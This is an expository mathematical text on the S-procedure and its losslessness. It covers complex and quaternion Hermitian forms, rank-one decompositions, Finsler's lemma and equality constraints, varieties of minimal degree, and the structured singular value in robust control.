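Over the complex numbers, the S-procedure is lossless for two constraints, even when the functions have linear terms. The theorem does not require a definite combination or a minimum number of variables. Complex variables make this possible because each one amounts to two linked copies of a real variable. More copies allow more constraints, and with enough copies the problem becomes its SDP relaxation.

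### Hermitian forms and the complex rank count

A complex matrix A is Hermitian if it equals its conjugate transpose A*. Then z*Az is real for every z in Cⁿ, and the function z*Az is called a Hermitian form. Examples on C² are |z₁|² − |z₂|², Re(z̄₁z₂) and Im(z̄₁z₂), where the bar denotes the complex conjugate. Multiplying z by a phase, which is a number e^(iθ) of modulus one, leaves every Hermitian form unchanged, just as replacing x by −x leaves a real quadratic form unchanged. The definitions of the joint range, the multipliers and the relaxation stay the same, except that X now ranges over Hermitian positive semidefinite matrices.

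To compare with the real case, write z = x + iy and A = S + iK, where S is real and symmetric and K is real and antisymmetric. Then

> z*Az = x'Sx + y'Sy − 2x'Ky.

The same matrix S acts on both real vectors, and K links them. So every complex problem in n variables can be written as a real problem in 2n variables, but most real problems of that size do not have this structure.

In the complex case, the rank count changes only because the perturbation H of an extreme solution X = VV* of rank r is an r × r Hermitian matrix. H has r real diagonal entries and r(r − 1)/2 complex entries above them, so it has r² real parameters instead of r(r + 1)/2. If m equations have a solution, they therefore have one with r² ≤ m. A solvable system of up to three equations thus has a solution of rank at most one, whereas the real case guarantees this only for up to two. An exact test in robust control for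 systems with up to three uncertain blocks relies on this count.

The Toeplitz–Hausdorff theorem, from the late 1910s, follows: the pairs (z*Az, z*Bz) form a convex set as z ranges over the unit sphere of Cⁿ. Any point in the convex hull of these pairs equals (tr AX, tr BX) for some X ⪰ 0 with trace 1. Fixing the trace and these two values gives three equations, so some matrix zz* satisfies them all. For n = 2, where Brickman's real version fails, the pairs (|z₁|² − |z₂|², 2Re(z̄₁z₂)) fill the unit disc, and z = (1, i)/√2 gives its centre. Real unit vectors give only the unit circle.

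If z can have any length, each of the three equations can specify the value of a form. Three Hermitian forms therefore have a convex joint range in every dimension, so the S-procedure is lossless for two constraints under the Slater condition.

### Two constraints with linear terms

Fradkov and Yakubovich proved in 1973 that the result still holds when the functions include linear terms. Let f, g₁ and g₂ have the form z*Az + 2Re(b*z) + c, and suppose g₁ > 0 and g₂ > 0 at some point. Then f ≥ 0 wherever g₁ ≥ 0 and g₂ ≥ 0 if and only if multipliers exist.

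If there are no multipliers, the rank count gives a counterexample (t, z) to the homogenised implication. As in the real proof for one constraint, only the points that homogenisation adds, those with t = 0, need checking. The vector z is then a direction in which the quadratic part of f is negative and those of g₁ and g₂ are nonnegative. If z̄ satisfies both constraints strictly, then at z̄ + λe^(iθ)z with λ > 0, the part of gᵢ that is linear in λ is 2λ·Re(e^(iθ)cᵢ) for some complex number cᵢ. This is nonnegative for all θ in a closed half circle. Any two closed half circles share a point, so some θ makes both linear parts nonnegative. For that θ, both constraints stay satisfied as λ grows, while f tends to minus infinity.

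For a real direction, the only possible phases are 1 and −1, and the two constraints x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0 from the first section need opposite phases. With three constraints, the argument fails even in the complex case, because three half circles need not share a point.

Beck and Eldar (2006), in *Strong Duality in Nonconvex Quadratic Optimization with Two Quadratic Constraints*, use the theorem to solve optimisation problems. The minimum of f under the constraints is the largest λ for which the constraints imply f − λ ≥ 0. Replacing this implication with its certificate gives the dual problem, a semidefinite program in λ and the two multipliers. If some point satisfies both constraints strictly and the minimum is finite, the dual attains the same value.

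Let A₀, A₁ and A₂ be the matrices of f, g₁ and g₂, and b₀, b₁ and b₂ the vectors in their linear terms. Assume also that A₀ − αA₁ − βA₂ is positive definite for some α, β ≥ 0, which is automatic if f is strictly convex or if one constraint is (meaning that −g₁ or −g₂ is strictly convex). Then a point z is a minimiser exactly when there are multipliers α, β ≥ 0 such that

- z satisfies both constraints;
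- αg₁(z) = βg₂(z) = 0;
- (A₀ − αA₁ − βA₂)z + b₀ − αb₁ − βb₂ = 0;
- A₀ − αA₁ − βA₂ ⪰ 0.

The first three are the usual conditions for a stationary point, which in a nonconvex problem may be far from optimal. The fourth ensures that the point is a global minimiser, as it does in the trust region subproblem of minimising a quadratic function over a ball.

One can also use these conditions to find a minimiser from the optimal multipliers. If the matrix in the fourth condition is positive definite, the third condition is a linear system with one solution. Otherwise its solutions form an affine subspace, and one has to find a point there that meets the first two conditions. When one constraint is strictly convex, Beck and Eldar find such a point by solving at most two trust region subproblems and, in the hardest case, a quartic equation in one real unknown.

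### Three complex constraints

Fradkov states that the S-procedure is in general lossy for three Hermitian constraints. In the rank count, f and three constraints make four equations, and r² ≤ 4 allows rank two. Two complex variables are enough for an example:

> if |z₁|² ≥ |z₂|², Re(z̄₁z₂) ≥ 0 and Im(z̄₁z₂) ≥ 0, then Re(z̄₁z₂) + Im(z̄₁z₂) ≥ |z₂|².

If z₁ = 0, the first constraint forces z₂ = 0. Otherwise we can scale z by a complex number so that z₁ = 1. Writing z₂ = a + ib, we have a, b ≥ 0 and a² + b² ≤ 1, so a and b lie between 0 and 1, and therefore a + b ≥ a² + b². The implication is therefore true, and z = (1, (1 + i)/2) satisfies the constraints strictly. But the identity matrix is the sum of zz* over z = (1, 0) and z = (0, 1). All three constraint forms are zero on it, and the form to be bounded is −1. The identity matrix is thus a relaxed counterexample, so no multipliers exist.

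The dimension matters here, as it did for three real forms. According to a theorem of Au-Yeung and Poon, which Pólik and Terlaky cite, three Hermitian forms have a convex joint range on the unit sphere if n ≥ 3. If four Hermitian forms have a definite combination, a change of coordinates turns it into |z|², and the theorem then implies that their joint range is convex, just as Brickman's theorem leads to Polyak's. So the S-procedure loses nothing with three complex constraints without linear terms if n ≥ 3, the Slater condition holds and the four matrices have a definite combination. The example above has such a combination, but only two variables. For four complex constraints, the test of Ai, Liang and Yuan applies to individual problems.

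### Rank-one decompositions

The rank count guarantees a rank-one matrix with the right values. A rank-one decomposition produces such matrices step by step and gives each of them an equal share of the total. For a real matrix X ⪰ 0 of rank r and a symmetric matrix G, Sturm and Zhang showed how to write

> X = x₁x₁' + … + xᵣxᵣ', with xⱼ'Gxⱼ = ⟨G, X⟩/r for every j.

Huang and Zhang did the same for two matrices at once over the complex numbers. In *Quaternion matrix decomposition and its theoretical implications*, He, Jiang and Zhu (2021) did it for four matrices over the quaternions, which are numbers a + bi + cj + dk, where a, b, c and d are real and the order of multiplication matters.

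The progression 1, 2, 4 comes from a single calculation. Suppose that all the vectors in the decomposition already have equal shares of G₁, …, Gₖ₋₁, but that u has too much of Gₖ and v too little. As in the proof of Polyak's theorem, replace the two vectors by combinations that leave uu* + vv* unchanged, here with a number ω of the given kind:

> (uω + v)/√(1 + |ω|²) and (−u + vω̄)/√(1 + |ω|²).

The shares of the earlier matrices do not change if Re(ω̄·u*Gⱼv) = 0 for each j < k. Each condition is one real linear equation in the components of ω. A nonzero real ω has only one component and in general can satisfy no such equation, while a complex ω can satisfy one and a quaternion can satisfy three. The equations leave a real factor of ω free, and solving a quadratic equation for that factor gives the first new vector the right share of Gₖ. So the number of matrices that the method can handle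 equals the number of real components of ω.

Such a decomposition yields a minimiser of the original problem from an optimal solution X of the relaxation, even with linear terms. Each vector in the decomposition satisfies every homogenised constraint, because its share of the constraint's value has the same sign as the total. At least one vector has a nonzero first coordinate t, since the squares |t|² add up to 1, and dividing that vector by t gives a feasible point of the original problem. The point is optimal because the dual matrix Y ⪰ 0 satisfies ⟨Y, X⟩ = 0, so x*Yx = 0 for each vector x in the decomposition. Huang and Zhang used this for two complex constraints, and He and colleagues for four quaternion constraints, both with linear terms.

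He and colleagues also prove that five quaternion Hermitian forms have a convex joint range in every dimension, and that the S-procedure is lossless for four constraints under the Slater condition. This agrees with the rank count. A 2 × 2 quaternion Hermitian matrix has six real parameters, two from its real diagonal entries and four from the quaternion above the diagonal, so five equations still guarantee rank one.

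### From complex solutions back to real ones

A real problem with two constraints and linear terms can also be read as a complex problem with real data. Its dual is then literally the same matrix inequality. Since the complex minimum equals the dual value, the difference between the real minimum and the complex one is exactly what the S-procedure loses. Beck and Eldar illustrate this with an example of Yuan's:

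> minimise −2x₁² + 2x₂² + 4x₁ subject to x₁² + x₂² ≤ 4 and (x₁ − 2)² + x₂² ≤ 1.

The constraints keep x₁ between 1 and 2, so the objective, 2x₁(2 − x₁) + 2x₂², is nonnegative. The real minimum is 0, at (2, 0). The best multipliers, 1 and 1, give only the lower bound −1. The complex problem attains this bound at z₁ = (7 + i√15)/4, z₂ = 0.

With real data, f(x + iy) = f(x) + y'Ay, where A is the matrix of the quadratic part. The imaginary part y is a second copy of the variable, and it appears only in the quadratic terms. In the example, the real part contributes 7/8 to the objective and the imaginary part contributes −15/8.

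Beck and Eldar compare the values that quadratic functions take at real and at complex vectors, and from this derive a sufficient condition for the real problem to have no gap. They state the condition in terms of the optimal multipliers, so one can check it in polynomial time after solving the dual. Polyak's theorem shows how such a condition arises. Assume that some real point satisfies both constraints strictly and that A₀ − αA₁ − βA₂ is positive definite for some α, β ≥ 0. Let Q be the same combination at the optimal multipliers, and let N be the null space of Q. The complex minimisers lie in a + N for some real vector a, and there are three cases.

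- If N contains only zero, the minimiser is a itself. It is real, so there is no gap.
- If N has dimension at least two, take a complex minimiser in a + N. The values of g₁, g₂ and t² at its homogenised version are sums of the values at two real vectors, one for the real part and one for the imaginary part. On a + N, these are three real forms in at least three variables. They have a definite combination, because on N, where Q vanishes, the positive definite matrix A₀ − αA₁ − βA₂ reduces to a combination of A₁ and A₂. By Polyak's theorem, a single real vector has the same three values, and it is a real minimiser.
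- If N has dimension one, there are only two variables after homogenisation, and a gap is possible. In Yuan's example Q is diagonal with entries 0 and 4, so N has dimension one.

In preliminary simulations by Beck and Eldar, their condition held with high probability for random problems whose feasible set is the intersection of a ball and an ellipsoid. Results on random data are weak evidence about problems with a fixed structure, but Beck and Eldar also identify two classes of problems in which the condition always holds.

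### More than two copies

A real symmetric matrix A takes the value x'Ax + y'Ay at x + iy, which is the sum over two unlinked copies. With r copies the value is

> x₁'Ax₁ + … + xᵣ'Axᵣ = ⟨A, X⟩, where X = x₁x₁' + … + xᵣxᵣ'.

The matrices X that arise this way are the positive semidefinite matrices of rank at most r, so a relaxed counterexample is genuine if its rank is at most r. By the real rank count, the rank can be reduced to at most r when there are fewer than (r + 1)(r + 2)/2 equations. One equation is for f, which leaves (r + 1)(r + 2)/2 − 2 constraints. Pólik and Terlaky prove this, and show that one more constraint is allowed if n ≥ r + 2 and the matrices have a definite combination. For two copies the formula gives four constraints, although their remark on complex vectors gives three. General Hermitian forms allow only two constraints because they include forms such as Im(z̄₁z₂),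 which has no real matrix.

Linear terms reduce the allowance sharply. Beck (2007), in *Quadratic Matrix Programming*, studies functions of an n × r matrix X,

> f(X) = Tr(X'AX) + 2Tr(B'X) + c,

in which the r columns share the quadratic matrix A but can have different linear terms. He proves that the SDP relaxation is exact for up to r constraints, whether equalities or inequalities. The problem must be feasible, and with inequalities written as fᵢ ≤ αᵢ, some combination A₀ + γ₁A₁ + … + γₘAₘ must be positive definite, with γᵢ ≥ 0 for the inequalities.

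| Copies r | Constraints without linear terms | Constraints with linear terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 13 | 4 |

The difference comes from homogenisation. Beck replaces the extra coordinate t by an r × r matrix Z so that each column can have its own linear term. The condition t² = 1 becomes ZZ' = I, which adds r(r + 1)/2 equations. With the r constraints, the total is one less than (r + 1)(r + 2)/2, so the relaxation has an optimal solution of rank at most r. The objective doesn't add an equation, because some optimal solution is an extreme point of the feasible set. Factoring the solution as WW', with the blocks Y and Z stacked in W, gives the minimiser X = YZ'.

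Repeated copies occur in robust least squares, which fits x to r linear equations with uncertain coefficients. If δ is the error in the coefficients of one equation, the squared residual has the quadratic part (δ'x)² = δ'(xx')δ. The matrix xx' is the same for all the equations, while the linear terms differ. Finding the worst error is therefore a problem with r copies, and the uncertainty set can have up to r constraints of Beck's type. For example, each unknown can have its own bound on the errors in its coefficients if there are at least as many equations as unknowns. Beck, Drori and Teboulle (2012), in *A new semidefinite programming relaxation scheme*, use further structure in such problems to construct a different relaxation that remains exact for more constraints.

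### The relaxation as a problem with copies

Every n × n positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of n matrices of the form xx'. With n copies, the rank limit therefore excludes nothing, and the problem is the SDP relaxation. For quadratic forms that satisfy the Slater condition, multipliers exist exactly when the following implication holds for all x₁, …, xₙ:

> if gᵢ(x₁) + … + gᵢ(xₙ) ≥ 0 for every i, then f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ) ≥ 0.

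The S-procedure is lossy when an implication holds for one copy of the variable but fails for several. By the rank count, it already fails for some number of copies r with r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m + 1, which is usually far fewer than n.

For functions with linear terms, the copies become points with weights that add up to 1, and possibly some directions to infinity. The constraints then have to hold only on average. The earlier claim that x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0 imply x(1 − x) ≥ 0 fails when these inequalities are averaged. The points −k and k + 1, each with weight 1/2, have the average 1/2, which satisfies both constraints. But x(1 − x) equals −k(k + 1) at both points, so its average has no lower bound as k grows.

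In the first section's lossy example in two real variables, the constraints y(2x − y) ≥ 0 and (y − x)(3x − y) ≥ 0 imply (y − x)(2x − y) ≥ 0. This implication fails with two copies of the variables, which we can combine into one complex vector. Replacing x², xy and y² by |x|², Re(x̄y) and |y|² gives the Hermitian versions of the forms. At x = 2, y = 3 + i√3, both constraint forms are zero and the conclusion's form equals −2. The implication in the example with three constraints in R³ also fails for complex vectors. At √2(1, ω, ω²), where ω is a complex cube root of 1, the forms have the same values as at the relaxed counterexample.

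Both implications are true for real vectors but false for complex ones. So when the search for multipliers fails on a real problem, moving to complex variables does not help prove the real implication. The S-procedure loses nothing on the complex versions of these problems because the implications it would have to prove are false.

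## Equality constraints and Finsler's lemma

An equality h(x) = 0 amounts to the two inequalities h(x) ≥ 0 and −h(x) ≥ 0. Their multipliers τ₊ and τ₋ enter the certificate only through the difference τ₊ − τ₋, which can be any real number. For one equality, the S-procedure therefore looks for a real μ, of either sign, with

> f(x) + μh(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

An equality constraint can be written as two opposite inequalities, but no point satisfies both strictly, so the Slater condition fails and most of the theorems above do not apply. The S-procedure still loses nothing with one quadratic equality, except in borderline cases. It also loses nothing with any number of linear equalities, but it usually does lose something with two or more quadratic ones.

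### Finsler's lemma

For symmetric n × n matrices A and B, with any n, Finsler's lemma states:

> x'Ax > 0 for every nonzero x with x'Bx = 0 if and only if A + μB is positive definite for some real μ.

If A + μB is positive definite, then x'Ax = x'(A + μB)x > 0 wherever x'Bx = 0 and x ≠ 0. For the converse, note that the unit vectors with x'Bx = 0 form a compact set, so x'Ax is at least some ε > 0 on it. The form x'(A − εI)x is then nonnegative wherever x'Bx = 0. In other words, the joint range of A − εI and B misses the ray of points (u, 0) with u < 0. The joint range is convex by Dines's theorem, so a line through the origin separates it from the ray:

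> α₀x'(A − εI)x + α₁x'Bx ≥ 0 for every x, with α₀ ≥ 0 and α₀, α₁ not both zero.

If α₀ > 0, set μ = α₁/α₀. Then A + μB ⪰ εI, so A + μB is positive definite. The sign of α₁ is unrestricted because the second coordinate is zero everywhere on the ray.

If α₀ = 0, then B or −B is positive semidefinite. Suppose B ⪰ 0. Then any large enough μ works. Otherwise there would be unit vectors xₖ with xₖ'Axₖ + k·xₖ'Bxₖ ≤ 0 for k = 1, 2, 3, …, and any limit point x of these vectors would satisfy x'Bx = 0 and x'Ax ≤ 0, contrary to the assumption.

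Finsler's lemma is easy to confuse with Calabi's theorem, which concerns two forms with no common zero besides the origin when n ≥ 3. Wang, Sheu and Nguyen (2026) report in *Last two pieces of the puzzle for unsolvability of a system* that two earlier writers called Calabi's theorem a rediscovery of Finsler's. But Calabi assumes less, since his hypothesis allows x'Ax to be positive at some zeros of x'Bx and negative at others. For n ≥ 3, the path argument in the proof of Polyak's theorem rules this out, so Finsler's lemma applies to A or to −A.

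This can happen for n = 2, as it does for the earlier pair x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂. Every combination of these forms has trace zero, so none is definite. The pair does not contradict Finsler's lemma, whose hypothesis fails because x₁² − x₂² takes both signs where x₁x₂ = 0. Wang and colleagues list both Finsler's lemma and Calabi's theorem as direct consequences of Dines's theorem. But convexity alone does not imply Calabi's theorem, since the joint range of this pair is the whole plane, which is convex.

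### Linear equalities

Let C be a p × n matrix, so that Cx = 0 is a system of p linear equalities. They all hold exactly when |Cx|² = x'C'Cx is zero, so they are equivalent to the single quadratic equality x'Bx = 0, where B = C'C. By Finsler's lemma, x'Ax is positive for every nonzero solution of Cx = 0 if and only if A + μC'C is positive definite for some μ.

The other way to handle linear equalities is to eliminate variables. If the columns of N form a basis of the solutions of Cx = 0, then every solution is x = Ny, and the test becomes N'AN ≻ 0 (positive definite). Both tests hold exactly when x'Ax > 0 for every nonzero x with Cx = 0, so they always agree. For example, x₁x₂ is positive on the line x₁ = x₂ away from the origin. Substituting x₁ = x₂ = y gives y², and x₁x₂ + μ(x₁ − x₂)² is positive definite for every μ > 1/4.

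*Existence of Continuous or Constant Finsler's Variables for Parameter-Dependent Systems* (2017) lists a third equivalent test, which is that some n × p matrix X satisfies A + XC + C'X' ≻ 0. In this test, the multiplier for each equality is a linear function of x instead of a number. The paper also notes that the two multiplier tests do not need the usual assumption that Cx = 0 has a nonzero solution.

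The tests still agree when there are also quadratic inequalities. Suppose we want to show that x'Fx > 0 for every nonzero x satisfying Cx = 0 and x'Gᵢx ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, m. Fix τ₁, …, τₘ ≥ 0 and let A = F − τ₁G₁ − … − τₘGₘ. By Finsler's lemma, A + μC'C is positive definite for some μ exactly when N'AN is positive definite. Hence the same τᵢ work before and after eliminating the constraint Cx = 0.

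Linear equalities therefore do not count towards the number of constraints in a losslessness theorem. The theorem's hypotheses then apply to the reduced matrices N'FN and N'GᵢN. Elimination lowers the number of variables, but it can also create a definite combination, because a combination of the Gᵢ may be positive definite on the solutions of Cx = 0 even if it is not on the whole space. Equalities with constants, Cx = d, become Cx − td = 0 after homogenisation and need no separate treatment. The equations linking one layer of a neural network to the next have this form.

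### When the inequality is not strict

If we assume only that x'Ax ≥ 0 wherever x'Bx = 0, the proof above works with ε = 0, provided that α₀ is not zero. It cannot be zero if B is indefinite, meaning that x'Bx takes both signs. So for indefinite B, the non-strict version of Finsler's lemma guarantees that A + μB ⪰ 0 for some μ.

For semidefinite B it can fail. Take

> A = [[0, 1], [1, 0]] and B = diag(1, 0), so that x'Ax = 2x₁x₂ and x'Bx = x₁².

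If x₁² = 0, then 2x₁x₂ = 0, so the implication is true. But A + μB has determinant −1 for every μ, so it is never positive semidefinite. Substituting x₁ = 0 gives the zero form, which passes the non-strict test. Substitution can therefore prove non-strict implications that a numerical multiplier cannot.

One remedy is to let the multiplier of a linear equality be a linear function, as in the test with X. In the example, subtracting 2x₂ times x₁ from 2x₁x₂ leaves zero. This always works for linear equalities. In coordinates where Cx = 0 means that the first few coordinates vanish, the terms XC + C'X' can cancel all products of these coordinates with the others and add any multiple of their squares. This leaves N'AN, which is positive semidefinite by assumption.

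A second remedy is to allow an arbitrarily small error. For every ε > 0,

> 2x₁x₂ + εx₂² + x₁²/ε = (x₁/√ε + √ε·x₂)² ≥ 0.

The multiplier 1/ε grows without bound as ε approaches 0, so a solver may return very large multipliers for a true statement that has no exact certificate. *S-Lemma with Equality and Its Applications* (Xia, Wang and Sheu, 2014) proves such an approximate version for functions with linear terms, when the constraint function does not take both positive and negative values.

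Xia and colleagues credit Anstreicher and Wright with an exact condition for semidefinite B. Given that x'Ax ≥ 0 on the null space of B, a multiplier μ exists if and only if every x with Bx = 0 and x'Ax = 0 also satisfies Ax = 0. To see that the condition is necessary, note that x'(A + μB)x = 0 at any such x. If A + μB is positive semidefinite, it must then map x to zero, and since Bx = 0, Ax = 0 as well. In the example, x = (0, 1) violates the condition because Ax = (1, 0).

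*LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) lists the indefinite and semidefinite cases as separate lemmas, but one test covers every B. A multiplier exists if and only if x'Ax ≥ 0 wherever x'Bx = 0, and Ax = 0 wherever both Bx = 0 and x'Ax = 0. The argument for necessity did not depend on the sign of B, and for indefinite B the second condition follows from the first.

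Control theorists have since extended the lemma to matrix unknowns, which can represent all the linear systems consistent with some measured data. *A Matrix Finsler's Lemma with Applications to Data-Driven Control* (2021) does so without a Slater condition, for matrices with a particular block structure. *Quadratic matrix inequalities with applications to data-based control* (2022) replaces the Slater condition with a condition on null spaces, without which the theorem is false in general.

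### One quadratic equality with linear terms

Now let f(x) = x'Ax + 2a'x + c and h(x) = x'Bx + 2b'x + d, and suppose that h takes both positive and negative values. The S-lemma with equality, due to Xia and colleagues, says that f ≥ 0 wherever h = 0 if and only if f + μh ≥ 0 everywhere for some real μ, with one exception. The equivalence fails exactly when h has no quadratic part and f is nonnegative on the hyperplane h = 0 without being convex. (A then has exactly one negative eigenvalue.)

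Their example of the exception is f = x₁² − x₂² and h = x₂. On the line x₂ = 0, f equals x₁², but adding a constant multiple of x₂ cannot compensate for −x₂² elsewhere. A linear multiplier again works, since f + x₂·h = x₁². Eliminating x₂ also works, so the exception is harmless for anyone who treats linear equalities separately.

Wang and colleagues recount Nguyen and Sheu's 2019 geometric explanation. The multiplier fails to exist exactly when the set where f < 0 consists of two separate pieces, with h positive on one and negative on the other. In the example, the pieces are the wedges above and below the lines x₂ = ±x₁. A function h with a quadratic part cannot separate two such pieces. Let v be a direction with v'Av < 0. Far out along v and −v, f is negative, and the two ends lie in different pieces. If v'Bv were nonzero, h would have the same sign at both ends, so v'Bv = 0 for every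 such v. These directions form an open set, so B = 0.

The theorem makes some problems of degree four solvable. Xia and colleagues mention the double-well problem, which is to minimise

> ½(½|Qx − c|² − d)² + ½x'Ax − a'x, with Q ≠ 0.

Replacing the expression in brackets with a new variable z makes the objective quadratic and adds the equality constraint ½|Qx − c|² − d − z = 0. The left side takes both signs because z is free, and it has a quadratic part because Q is not zero. So the S-procedure finds the exact minimum whenever there is one.

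Strict inequalities behave less well once there are linear terms. The function x₁² is positive on the hyperbola x₁x₂ = 1, but x₁² + μ(x₁x₂ − 1) is not positive everywhere for any μ. If μ ≠ 0, its quadratic part is indefinite, and if μ = 0, it vanishes on the line x₁ = 0. The cause is that x₁² comes arbitrarily close to zero far out on the hyperbola. Wang and colleagues give the complete answer for an h that takes both signs. If f > 0 wherever h = 0, exactly one of three things is true:

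- f + μh is positive everywhere for some μ;
- a single μ makes f + μh nonnegative, its minimum 0 is attained, and h has one constant sign, never zero, on the set of minimisers;
- h = 0 separates the set f ≤ 0 into two pieces.

The hyperbola belongs to the second case, where μ = 0 and h = −1 on the line of minimisers.

### Several quadratic equalities

Two quadratic equalities can already encode a choice of signs. If x₁² = x₂² = x₃², then x is a multiple of a vector with entries ±1. On these vectors

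> f = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + x₃) ≥ 0,

because each factor is either 0 or 2x₁. Yet no multipliers exist. The matrix X with 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere is positive semidefinite, gives both x₁² − x₂² and x₂² − x₃² the value 0, and gives f the value −1. Among three signs, two must agree, whereas the relaxation replaces the signs by vectors, and three vectors in a plane can all point away from each other at 120 degrees.

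A substitute for the Slater condition does not help here. *Constrained Phase Noise Estimation in OFDM Using Scattered Pilots Without Decision Feedback* (Mathecken, Riihonen and colleagues, 2016) uses the S-procedure with several equalities in complex variables to correct distorted radio signals. Its regularity condition requires points whose vectors of constraint values span the whole space and have a positively weighted sum equal to zero. This generalises the requirement that a single h take both signs, and it rules out a separating plane that gives f zero weight. The sign example satisfies the condition, since the constraint values at the three unit vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1), which sum to zero. The S-procedure fails in that example because the joint range is not convex.

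Other systems of equalities lose nothing, even though they contain more equations. In four variables, consider

> x₀x₂ = x₁², x₀x₃ = x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ = x₂².

The solutions are the multiples of (1, t, t², t³) for real t, and of (0, 0, 0, 1). If each line through the origin counts as one point, they form a curve called the twisted cubic. On this curve a quadratic form f becomes a polynomial in t of degree at most six. If this polynomial is nonnegative, it is a sum of two squares p(t)² + q(t)², where p and q have degree at most three. Each is a linear form evaluated at (1, t, t², t³), so f minus the squares of these two linear forms vanishes on the curve. Every quadratic form that vanishes on the curve is a weighted sum of the three constraint functions x₀x₂ − x₁², x₀x₃ − x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ − x₂², and the weights give the multipliers.

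### The minimal-degree criterion

A theorem from algebraic geometry distinguishes these cases. Let V be the set of common zeros, real and complex, of some quadratic forms in n variables, where each line through the origin again counts as one point. This set lies in a projective space of dimension n − 1. Its codimension e is n − 1 minus its dimension, and its degree is the number of points in which it meets a general linear subspace of dimension e. The twisted cubic has codimension two, and it has degree three because a plane meets it where a cubic polynomial in t vanishes.

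Blekherman, Smith and Velasco (2013), in *Sums of squares and varieties of minimal degree*, assume that V is irreducible (not a union of two smaller sets of this kind), that it lies in no hyperplane, and that its real points are dense, meaning that a polynomial which vanishes at all of them vanishes on the whole of V. They prove that every quadratic form that is nonnegative on the real points of V is a sum of squares plus a form vanishing on V if and only if

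> degree of V = e + 1,

which is the smallest degree such a set can have. If the constraint functions span all the quadratic forms that vanish on V, this is exactly losslessness for every f. The proviso matters. In the failed example with x₁² = 0, the form x₁x₂ also vanishes on the solution set, but it is not a multiple of the constraint function.

The sign example shows where the number e + 1 comes from, although its solution set is reducible. The set consists of four points in a projective plane, p₁ = (1, 1, −1), p₂ = (1, −1, 1), p₃ = (−1, 1, 1) and p₄ = (1, 1, 1), so e = 2. Only three vectors in R³ can be linearly independent, and indeed p₄ = p₁ + p₂ + p₃. The value of a linear form at p₄ is therefore the sum of its values at the other three points. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this sum is at most three times the sum of the squares, so

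> p₁p₁' + p₂p₂' + p₃p₃' − ⅓p₄p₄' ⪰ 0.

This matrix is 4/3 times the relaxed counterexample X. It gives a negative weight to p₄, the only one of the four points at which f is positive. Three independent points would have no such relation. One could choose linear forms ℓᵢ that equal 1 at pᵢ and 0 at the other two points, and f would agree with f(p₁)ℓ₁² + f(p₂)ℓ₂² + f(p₃)ℓ₃² on the set. For a larger set V, the proof that too high a degree causes loss intersects V with a linear subspace to get finitely many points, then uses the same inequality, adjusted for complex points.

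In general, m quadratic equalities in enough variables define a set of codimension m and degree 2ᵐ, which exceeds the minimal degree, m + 1, unless m = 1. This is why the S-procedure is usually lossy with several quadratic equalities. Blekherman and colleagues show that an irreducible V of codimension e satisfies at most e(e + 1)/2 independent quadratic equations, and that V has minimal degree exactly when it satisfies that many. The twisted cubic has codimension two and satisfies three, the maximum. Dropping the middle equation, x₀x₃ = x₁x₂, adds a line to the solution set, raises the degree to four and makes the S-procedure lossy.

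The irreducible lossless sets form three families:

- the zero set of one indefinite quadratic form, which is the non-strict Finsler lemma again;
- sets on which all the 2 × 2 minors of a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix of variables vanish;
- rational normal scrolls, a family that includes the twisted cubic and whose equations are also 2 × 2 minors.

*Do Sums of Squares Dream of Free Resolutions?* (Blekherman, Sinn and Velasco, 2016) extends the theorem to reducible sets, replacing the condition on the degree with an algebraic condition, 2-regularity. Eisenbud and others showed that V is 2-regular exactly when, for every linear subspace that meets V in finitely many points, those points are linearly independent. The set in the sign example fails this test because the whole plane meets it in all four of its points, which are linearly dependent.

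Constraints of the form xᵢxⱼ = 0 can be represented by a graph with a vertex for each variable and an edge between any two variables whose product is not constrained to be zero. Blekherman, Sinn and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sums of Squares* that the S-procedure is lossless exactly when this graph is chordal, meaning that every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge joining two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. For example, in the variables x, y, z and w, the constraints xw = 0 and yw = 0 give a triangle with one extra edge, which is chordal, so the S-procedure is lossless.

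The constraints x₁x₃ = 0 and x₂x₄ = 0 leave a cycle of four vertices without a shortcut, and they are lossy. Let

> f = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₃ + 2x₃x₄ − 2x₄x₁.

At any solution, at most two variables are nonzero, and they are neighbours on the cycle, so f reduces to (xᵢ + xⱼ)² or (xᵢ − xⱼ)². The multipliers can change only the entries of the matrix of f in positions (1, 3) and (2, 4) and their mirror images. If the resulting matrix were positive semidefinite, its entries would be the inner products of four unit vectors v₁, …, v₄. The entries equal to 1 would force v₁ = v₂ = v₃ = v₄, but the entry −1 would force v₄ = −v₁, which is a contradiction. The ReLU activation function max(0, v), used in many neural networks, also produces an equality of this kind, y(y − v) = 0, but this equality comes with linear inequalities, which the minimal-degree criterion does not cover.

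## Structured uncertainty in robust control

Robust control, the part of control theory that deals with imperfectly known systems, often produces S-procedure problems with many constraints, because each uncertain component of a system contributes at least one. The S-procedure loses nothing with up to three uncertain components if they are complex and time-invariant, and with any number if they may vary arbitrarily over time.

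### The structured singular value

Let M be a known complex n × n matrix and Δ an unknown one. In a feedback loop, M turns a signal p into q = Mp, and Δ turns q back into p = Δq. The loop is singular if these equations have a nonzero solution, which happens exactly when det(I − MΔ) = 0. In applications, M describes how the known part of the system responds at one frequency, and a singular loop can sustain an oscillation at that frequency without outside input.

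The matrix Δ is block-diagonal, with one block for each uncertain component. A full block can be any complex matrix of its size. A repeated scalar block has the form δI, where δ is an unknown complex number that enters the system in several places. The structured singular value is

> μ(M) = 1 / min{‖Δ‖ : Δ has the given block structure and det(I − MΔ) = 0},

where ‖Δ‖ is the largest singular value of Δ. If no such Δ exists, μ(M) = 0. Doyle and Safonov introduced this quantity independently in 1982. For a single full block, μ(M) is ‖M‖, and for a single repeated scalar block it is the spectral radius of M.

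The test for a whole system uses μ at each frequency. Mushtaq, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) recall in *Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty* that a loop that is stable for Δ = 0 stays stable for every time-invariant Δ of norm at most 1 exactly when the maximum of μ(M(iω)) over all frequencies ω is below 1. Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so engineers usually compute bounds instead.

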